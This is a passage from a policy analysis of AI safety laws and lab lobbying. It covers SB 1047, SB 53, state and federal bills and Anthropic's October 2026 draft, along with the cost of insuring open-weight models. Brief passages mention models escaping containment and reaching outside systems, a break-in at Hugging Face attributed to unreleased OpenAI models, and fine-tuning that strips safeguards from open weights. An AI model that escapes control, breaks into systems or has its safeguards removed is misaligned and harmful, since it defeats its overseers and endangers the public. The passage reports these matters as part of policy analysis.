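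It is harder to say which developers would have gained from letting the state sue before any harm occurred. If the state had adopted standards like those in Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic's rivals would have had more to change, but Anthropic did not count on that. It described its policy as less than a year old and said that the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. It thought a new agency with no experience building frontier models could easily choose the wrong standards. An agency setting risk-based premiums would have to make similar judgments about developers' practices.

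Wiener said that amendments in August took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain of this. The letter set out arguments on both sides and did not ask him to sign.

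Anthropic listed the duty to adopt a protocol and be honest about it among the bill's benefits. It wrote that some companies still had no such policy and others had been vague about theirs. It also liked the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol, saying that it invested heavily in safety and wanted to see the same attitude rewarded across the industry. Both provisions would have been more expensive for less careful rivals than for Anthropic. Anthropic expected the burden on "companies like ours" to be feasible and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller players.

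Anthropic's main remaining worry was the annual audit. The state would issue binding rules for auditors, who would decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and Anthropic feared that this might bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred. The audit was also a fixed cost, which weighs more on smaller firms, and Anthropic's 2024 revenue was a tiny fraction of Google's.

In its August letter, Anthropic also came closer than any of the other companies to discussing premiums. It wrote that disclosure alone would let a company publish weak practices and face only public disapproval, so the law should add stronger incentives. It gave three possible ones: stricter liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, and "regulation of insurance." It did not say what the insurance rules should be, who should pay for them or whether government should cover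 any losses. The phrase could equally mean risk-based premiums or a simple requirement to carry insurance.

Anthropic also thought the detailed rules it objected to might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years (between August 2026 and August 2027).

### OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk on SB 1047

On the day Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that frontier AI is a national security matter and that the federal government should regulate it. He said federal agencies have the experts on biological and nuclear weapons, and states hiring their own would compete for the same few people. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

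Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right. Kwon objected to enforcement by state agencies, but not to the protocols, the audits or the shutdown requirement, and he never claimed that OpenAI could not afford them. He wrote that OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House had reinforced its existing practices. The federal bills he offered as better examples would have given the government's AI safety institute formal backing, opened up computing resources for researchers and paid for AI education. As he described them, none would have imposed safety duties on developers.

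Google registered as "oppose unless amended," according to an Assembly committee analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Of the developers discussed here, it had the most to lose in total because it would have had to comply as both a developer and a cloud company. Anthropic's July letter lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the startup Magic among the companies that already had safety frameworks like those the bill required, so writing a protocol would have been little extra work for Google.

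Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, supported the bill. A few days after OpenAI's letter, he wrote on X that California should probably pass it, and that he had long wanted AI regulated like any other technology that could endanger the public. Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) that xAI's head of legal then signed a letter of support, along with other current and former employees of leading AI companies. xAI is not on Anthropic's list of companies with safety frameworks, so it may have had more to do than its rivals to comply with the bill, yet Musk supported it with less reservation than Anthropic did.

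Business groups asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition, complained of "unrealistic guarantees," liability regardless of fault, mandatory kill switches and the same identity checks that Anthropic had wanted removed. The first two complaints were out of date. Anthropic's July letter shows that an earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, but the bill sent to Newsom required reasonable care. According to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*, another coalition, which included the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the amendments.

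### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

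The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations but drops its $100 million training-cost requirement. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, including basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone might die or be seriously hurt. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion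 of damage in a single incident. They also may not punish employees who work on safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Its report on each model must summarize the tests for catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must also give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

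Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. SB 1047's penalties could have been a hundred times as high for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The gap is partly due to late concessions to opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

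SB 53 has much in common with what Anthropic had requested a year earlier. Companies choose the contents of their own frameworks, the deadline for most incident reports is the 15 days Anthropic had suggested, the whistleblower rules leave out contractors, and cloud customers face no identity checks. But the law has no equivalent of the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, so it gives a developer with a better framework than its rivals' no advantage after a catastrophe.

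### Anthropic's case for SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after legislators had amended it again. The company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing even if Washington had not agreed on any. It also said SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar frameworks.

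Anthropic's main argument was that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Suppose two developers each spend a month testing a model before release. If one quietly skips the tests, it reaches customers a month earlier, and the other is under pressure to skip them too. If both must publish their test results, neither can cut back unnoticed. Anthropic called this a level playing field. Senator Scott Wiener's office used the same phrase, saying that the bill would codify the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

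SB 53 makes it harder for developers to drop a commitment but doesn't forbid it. They must follow the framework they publish, though they can weaken it at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 could cost a careful developer more than a careless one. Each broken promise in a company's framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, so a company that makes fifty specific promises risks more fines than one that makes a few vague ones. The law might therefore encourage the stricter company to promise less. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for changes that would narrow this difference. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, regulators to be able to update the rules, and policymakers to recognize that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. It did not ask for the audits or the liability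 clause to be restored.

### OpenAI's alternative and the trade groups

OpenAI again preferred rules made outside California. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to align its rules with international standards and avoid duplicating them. The company had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it said already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

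OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Transformer describes this as a free pass to ignore the state's rules by following looser ones. The criticism is stronger for the federal agreement, whose terms could be almost anything.

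Legislators accepted a small part of the idea. The state may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are about as strict as its own or stricter, and a developer that follows those rules satisfies California's reporting requirement. Developers can't meet the safety framework requirement this way, and signing the European code doesn't count.

The Assembly committee's summary lists Anthropic as a supporter and no developer as an opponent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions to reflect the latest amendments. Google belongs to CCIA. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have taken a public position of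 its own on SB 53, but both signed at least the safety chapter of the European code. If OpenAI's account of that code is right, SB 53 would have required little new of them.

### The positions side by side

| Lab | Bill | Stated position | Stated reason | Did it already do what the bill required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended (July); benefits "likely outweigh" costs (August) | Catastrophic risk needs stronger incentives, but rules should stay flexible | Partly: it had a safety framework, but the audits and 72-hour reports were new duties |
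| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed | Federal government should regulate frontier AI; threat to innovation | Partly: it had a safety framework |
| Google | SB 1047 | Opposed unless amended | None given in the committee's list | Partly: it had a safety framework, but would also have faced the cloud rules |
| xAI (Musk) | SB 1047 | Musk supported it | AI should face rules like other dangerous technologies | Probably less than the others |
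| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed | Stops competition from eroding disclosure | Mostly, by its own account |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Wanted other regimes to count as compliance | Avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules | Mostly, by Anthropic's account |
| Google | SB 53 | No public position apparent | None | Mostly, by Anthropic's account |
| xAI (Musk) | SB 53 | No public position apparent | None | Partly: it had signed the European code's safety chapter |

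A company can also pursue its interests through trade groups, as Philip Morris did through private lobbying. Transformer reported in 2024 that every major AI developer, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against SB 1047 directly or belonged to an organization that was. Membership does not prove that a company agreed with the group's campaign, but while Anthropic was negotiating over the bill in its own name, it may also have been paying dues to a group trying to defeat it.

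## Whether cost-raising explains the labs' positions

Anthropic asked California to delete identity checks that would have burdened Google, and it endorsed SB 53 although that law gives a careful developer no advantage in court. Neither choice looks like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. But a company can want the same bill for several reasons, and two bills are too few to tell which reasons Anthropic had. Since then, New York and Illinois have passed laws, members of Congress have introduced a federal bill, and in October 2026 Politico published another that Anthropic had drafted.

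### Five reasons to support a safety law

A developer that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would look for rules that cover every serious competitor and raise their costs much more than its own. It would also want strict enforcement, because a rival that can evade a rule cheaply has little extra cost to pass on to its customers.

Developers could write similar letters to legislators for other reasons. A developer may want the law to copy its existing practice so that it never has to change, which benefits it even if its rivals already do the same things. Its leaders may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, in which case they should accept rules that cost their own company more than its rivals. The developer may care about its reputation with customers, staff and officials, and so sound stricter in public than in private. Or it may back a mild law to head off a harsh one, as Philip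 Morris did.

| Motive | What the developer would ask for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Strict, well-enforced rules that cover all major rivals | It asks for weak enforcement |
| Locking in its own practice | Rules that match what it already does | It asks for rules it does not yet meet |
| Belief in the risk | Rules that bind its own company, and stricter ones as incidents mount | It softens its proposals after serious incidents |
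| Reputation | Visible support for popular measures | It asks for stricter rules in private than in public |
| Avoiding harsher rules | A mild law that blocks stricter ones | It supports a minimum standard that other laws can exceed |

### New York and Illinois

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, makes frontier developers publish a safety framework, a summary of their tests and a report on each new model. Anthropic says it advocated for both laws, for Illinois's SB 315 and for the European code of practice. It already published such documents, so its support for the New York law fits nearly every row of the table.

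The Illinois law is more informative because it requires outside audits and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to replace a 72-hour deadline with 15 days, and the annual audit was its main remaining worry about SB 1047. Anthropic therefore supported two burdens in Illinois that it had resisted in California.

Anthropic had grown enormously in between, so the fixed cost of an audit mattered less to it. But in August 2024, when it was much smaller, it had already written that detailed rules might make sense in two to three years, and it changed its mind roughly on that schedule.

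Amodei tells investors about this record. According to an analysis from Fudan University, one of his policy essays credits the company with helping to pass all three state laws, which the analysis describes as advertising an early start on compliance. An early start benefits a company even if its rivals catch up within months, so advertising it fits the lock-in and reputation motives at least as well as cost-raising.

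### The federal bill that a cost-raiser could have backed

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

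The two then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it would preempt state law by stopping states from adding new obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

A safety leader that wanted to burden its rivals could have supported a bipartisan bill that provided for licensed auditors and an agency able to write stricter rules over time. Anthropic instead circulated its own draft, which its critics consider weaker on both points.

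Other companies' views on the bill are harder to read. Google's trade group, CCIA, wants one national standard but was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. A reporter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, said Meta had put $65 million into the midterm elections as part of its campaign on AI policy, then withdrew $25 million. Meta could be spending this way because it expects safety rules to cost it more than they cost others, but a general dislike of regulation would explain the spending just as well.

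### What Anthropic proposed in June

The obligations in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $400 million in annual AI revenue and $900 million in annual research spending would be exempt.

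Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a report on each major model, and an overall risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would review the risk report and publish its disagreements. To keep developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the proposed framework suggests licensing evaluators, rating them, assigning them at random or paying them from a common industry fund. That fund is the closest thing in the proposed framework to a shared charge like a backstop premium, and the proposal doesn't specify how developers would split the cost.

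The exemption for small developers is only weak evidence against the cost-raising explanation. A leader gains less from a charge when some rivals are exempt, but startups of that size take few of Anthropic's customers. The thresholds still cover Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the spending test would cover a rich newcomer before it sold anything. A company trying to raise rivals' costs would therefore lose little by sparing small firms, and the exemption makes a bill easier to pass.

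The way civil penalties are set does fit cost-raising. Coverage depends on a company's AI revenue, but penalties would grow with its global annual revenue, and Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1 percent, a company with $400 billion of revenue would owe $400 million for a violation, even if its AI business were no larger than Anthropic's. But only companies that broke the rules would pay, so Google would face no extra cost if it complied.

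The framework gave developers 15 days to report a critical incident, five times as long as Illinois allows. It also said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should override only the state rules it directly replaced, and complying with federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

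### The draft bill that Politico published

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, uses the framework's thresholds to describe who would be covered.

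Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

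Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the critics' main objections:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, without standards or a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
- The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.
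- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Bullock's view was milder than Calvin's. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also credits the draft with good security requirements and with rules for containment failures that the FRONTIER Act lacked.

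The bill's use of self-certified evaluators is the hardest part to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Suppose a rigorous evaluation costs $20 million and a perfunctory one costs $2 million. A developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous then pays ten times as much as a rival that only wants a certificate. If Anthropic is as careful as it claims, this system would raise its own costs more than its rivals'. A company trying to burden careless competitors would have insisted on licensed evaluators.

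### Protection from the government

The limits on blocking make more sense as self-protection than as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim thinks the draft reflects that experience. Bullock, quoted by thezvi, gives a more sympathetic version of this explanation, in which a company could take safety seriously and still want to weaken the powers that a hostile president could most easily abuse.

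Suspensions are also expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. A suspension that cut its sales by a tenth for three weeks would cost it about $190 million, almost nine times the yearly premium gap in the example of a $20 billion backstop. A developer comparing these costs would lobby mainly to limit suspensions.

Self-protection does not explain everything in the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft preserved state courts' role in deciding liability, and the June framework had rejected any legal immunity for developers that comply. A company concerned only with its own exposure would have asked for such immunity. OpenAI, by contrast, supported an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability. Anthropic appears more willing to pay for harm afterwards than to let officials stop its models beforehand.

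That preference is also the strongest evidence for cost-raising, since liability favors a safer developer over rivals that expect to pay damages. Anthropic had already defended liability in 2024 and might well see risk-based premiums the same way. But someone who believed AI was dangerous and wanted every developer to take more care would defend liability too.

### Anthropic's reply and the November revision

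Cimino answered the critics within days in a statement that thezvi reprints. He said that a federal law should override state laws only narrowly and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without any preemption. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used."

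He also defended the trigger of $1 billion or 50 people as taken directly from California law. That law, SB 53, uses the threshold to define the risks a company must plan for and disclose, whereas the draft requires the government to prove that harm on that scale is imminent before it can act. The break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen far below the threshold.

Cimino said the company had updated the June proposals after the summer's incidents. The draft would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, and would require developers to report a model that escaped containment and gained access to outside systems. These changes are evidence that the company's concern about the risk is real. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, thought they fell far short and noted that the draft was weaker than existing state laws in several places. He argued that,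 by the framework's own standard, it should not have overridden any state law.

On November 30 Amodei published an essay with five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed and to keep developers liable even when they comply. The table compares his three sets of terms.

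| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Licensing, ratings and random assignment as options | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Licensed testers or government agencies, plus evaluators with employee-like access |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including an agency order or a court case | Court order after proof of imminent catastrophe | Government may block release, training or internal use |
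| State law | Override narrowly, and only with a strong federal law | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | States may be stricter |
| Legal liability | Compliance gives no protection | State liability law stays | Compliance gives no protection |

The October draft is the weakest of the three on every point except liability. It was also the only one Anthropic did not publish, as one would expect if the motive were reputation. Cimino's explanation is that a draft for legislators has to be something they might pass, and that some of the newer ideas were not ready to become law.

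The timing is evidence that the labs wanted to avoid harsher rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a House majority of at least 259 to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Trahan announced on November 19 that her bill would let stricter state laws stand, and Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte. Eleven days after her announcement, Amodei also accepted that stricter state laws should stand. By then, a company that wanted influence over the next Congress had good reason to stop supporting preemption, whatever it believed about the merits.

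Parts of Amodei's essay go further than a motive to raise rivals' costs requires. He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, so he was asking for a rule his company does not meet. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

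A developer that believed in the danger could reasonably accept a long wait only if its rivals had to wait too. If Anthropic alone waited 75 days, it would fall 75 days behind, whereas an equal wait for everyone would leave the order unchanged. An equal wait would raise rivals' costs relative to Anthropic's only if the rivals depended more on their own models for research, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do.

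Amodei's demands on China, by contrast, would raise Chinese developers' costs while costing Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, almost nothing. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centers, and tighten measures against distillation. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. This is consistent with his other proposals, because a waiting period is riskier if competitors not bound by the law are close behind. In the three-firm model, a leader loses customers to any rival that the rules don't reach, which gives a commercial reason for the same demands.

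The essay got a cool reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and reports that safety experts thought the proposals were too weak.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics on the right have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping public rules to serve the firms they govern. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made the charge in 2025, after Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The magazine warned that rules favored by incumbents can keep new companies out and protect profits from competition. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused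 Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and harming startups.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a small network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic and to the effective altruism movement. Those ties do not prove the plan that the post alleges. But few organizations can test a frontier model, and if those few share a developer's assumptions about what matters, they may unintentionally rate the developer generously. Controlling who does the rating could therefore benefit a safety leader more than any particular rule.

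The cost-raising charge could hold even if the labs are sincere. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* doubts neither Anthropic's honesty nor its self-interest, and says federal policy on powerful models had come to look like a general version of what the company already did. On this view, Anthropic's warnings create demand for rules, the rules are modeled on its own practices, and its competitors pay to adapt.

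Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 could not have hurt startups because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The framework also partly answers Hot Air, because it would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and require them to disclose their funding, shareholdings and past employment. The October draft weakened that answer by letting evaluators certify themselves.

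The exemption answers most of the complaint about today's startups, but it does less for a company that grows past the threshold. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules fall especially heavily on smaller businesses. That is a trade group's argument, not a measurement, but arithmetic supports it for fixed costs. A $10 million annual audit program would cost 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.015 percent for one with $65 billion.

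Fixed penalties work the same way. The maximum of $1 million a day in the June discussion draft would equal almost three-quarters of the daily revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but about 1 percent of Anthropic's. Anthropic proposed penalties that grow with revenue, which would give up this advantage over smaller firms and an easy way to keep new competitors out, if that was its aim.

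Overall, the record only partly supports the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic has tried to write the rules that would govern it, and those rules have resembled its existing practice. But it has not consistently tried to make them expensive for American rivals. In the private draft, where it had the most control over the text, it chose rules that were cheaper and easier for everyone, including itself.

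### What could tell the motives apart

Philip Morris's motives became clear only because lawsuits made its internal files public. The labs' files could become public too. Eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. Memos estimating what a rule would cost each competitor would support the cost-raising explanation, while memos about suspensions, elections or recruitment would support the other explanations.

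Private requests to legislators are the next best evidence. Outsiders could have learned little from the October draft if Anthropic had expected to publish it. If a developer publicly endorsed licensed auditors but privately asked legislators to remove them, it would be protecting its reputation and its freedom to operate. If it privately asked for stricter auditors, it would be acting because it believed in the risk or because it wanted to burden its rivals.

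To separate the two motives, legislators could look at how a developer responds to a rule that would cost it more than its competitors. For example, if premiums were based on revenue, the largest developer would pay the most even if it were the safest. A developer trying to raise its rivals' costs would oppose that and ask for premiums based on risk, while a developer that mainly wanted a working backstop would accept either.

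## Why open-weight developers and late entrants would object

A safety leader that asked for risk-based premiums would have to overcome opposition from the companies that expected to pay the most. An open-weight developer, such as the French company Mistral, publishes its model's parameters, or weights, so others can run and alter the model outside its control. A late entrant reaches the frontier after the government has set the rules and has little safety record. Either could face a high premium no matter how careful it was.

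### Pricing a model that its developer cannot recall

If a developer discovers that a model on its own servers is helping people make biological weapons, it can block the requests, search its records for the people who made them, or switch the model off. If it had published the weights, it could do none of this, because the copies would be running on other people's computers. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and 21 other organizations signed it.

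Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* notes that a little fine-tuning (further training) can undo this.

These differences could make an open model much more expensive to insure. Suppose a closed model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and its developer retires it after two years. Its expected loss is $20 million a year, or $40 million in total. If the developer had published the model's weights, copies without safeguards might double the yearly chance, and people could keep using them for ten years. The expected loss would then be $40 million a year, or $400 million in total, so the developer would owe ten times as much in premiums for the same model, tested in the same way.

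That estimate is probably too high, because once someone publishes a better model, criminals will use that one and the old one will add little danger. If the expected loss halved every year, the total would be about $80 million, only twice the closed model's. But better software tools can make an old model more capable after release. A rating agency would have to guess how quickly the danger fades, without being able to observe how people use the model.

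Releasing an open model weaker than those already available adds little risk. A premium based only on added risk would fall mainly on whichever company published the most capable open model.

The premium would also be hard to collect. The government could not charge per use for downloaded copies, because nobody counts how often people use them. It could charge a fee for each release instead, but the developer may have little income to pay it from. If the developer earned $30 million a year by running the model for its own customers, an $80 million fee would take more than two and a half years of that revenue. Because it could not pass the fee on to people who download the model for free, it would have to absorb the cost or keep the weights private, so a high enough fee would work as a ban on open releases.

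The government could instead charge cloud companies that run open models for customers, because those companies know how much they sell. Companies that run the models on their own machines would still pay nothing.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

Open-weight developers would argue that their models deserve a discount. The Nvidia letter says that open models let many researchers find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders may not notice when those models fail.

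Outside scrutiny would help in rating a developer. An inspector needs the lab's cooperation to examine a closed model, but anyone can test an open one. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote in a letter about SB 1047 that regulators can more easily assess an open model's capabilities and risks. Scrutiny is less helpful after someone finds a flaw, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A hospital would probably install the corrected version, but a criminal who benefits from the flaw would keep the old one. Openness may therefore prevent accidents better than it prevents deliberate misuse.

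The argument about single points of failure matters to insurers because one defect could lead to many claims. If ten thousand companies were split evenly among ten unrelated models, a defect in one would affect about a thousand of them. But if most of those companies ran altered copies of the same open model, a defect in that model could affect nearly all of them. An insurer would care more about how many different models its customers used than about whether the weights were public.

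Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips and computing capacity. In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them. Nvidia replied that misuse is not unique to open systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face partly supports Nvidia's point, since unreleased OpenAI models were responsible. But OpenAI could shut those models down, which nobody could have done if strangers had been running downloaded copies.

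Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models themselves, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither has published an estimate of how much openness raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so a government setting premiums would have to choose a figure that one side was certain to dispute.

### From SB 1047 to the 2026 letter

SB 1047 showed how open-weight developers respond when a bill would hold them responsible for what others do with their models. In June 2024, Meta publicly criticized a state AI bill for the first time, objecting to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers." Meta also said that nobody had yet developed the safety tests the bill relied on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports Meta's argument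 that liability for events a developer cannot prevent would discourage open releases. Senator Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open-source models or cover startups.

In a joint letter, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They objected in particular to the duty to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance against critical harm, especially for altered copies. They wanted the law to divide responsibility among everyone involved in building and using a model, according to what each could do to prevent harm. A backstop that followed this principle would charge some of the premium to whoever alters the model or runs it for customers.

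The other big dispute was over shutdown duties. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source developers, read the bill as requiring a developer to be able to shut down its original model even after losing control of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and Hugging Face, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that no developer can shut down a model that others have downloaded. A California Assembly committee replied that the duty covered only models the developer controls, and the final text made that limit explicit.

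But the final bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a new model, with a new responsible developer, only if the extra training cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards could cost far less, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for most such copies. Understanding AI concluded that Meta might have been able to comply only by withholding the weights. Some of the bill's supporters thought Meta should withhold them if it could not show that releasing them was safe.

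Mistral does not appear to have commented on SB 1047. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, "only benefits," and that lawmakers should regulate how people use general-purpose models rather than the models themselves.

SB 53 has no shutdown duty or liability clause. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, although earlier in 2025 it had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice. Hugging Face and Mistral do not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that a state should not regulate developers beyond its borders, an objection that applies equally to SB 53. Meta's milder response suggests that it minded disclosure much less than responsibility for other people's copies of its models, and a risk-based premium would charge it for that responsibility.

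Hugging Face raised the same problem with California's AI Transparency Act, which would require developers to revoke licenses in some cases, even though open-source licenses are meant to be permanent. It joined GitHub, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments, this time only narrow ones.

By July 2026 Mistral had signed a letter whose signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," which Mensch had earlier denied. They still opposed what they called premature restrictions and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." A catastrophe premium would fail that test because it charges for harm that has not happened yet. The letter doesn't mention a backstop or any particular bill, and none of the four companies appears to have said publicly how a government should price a backstop.

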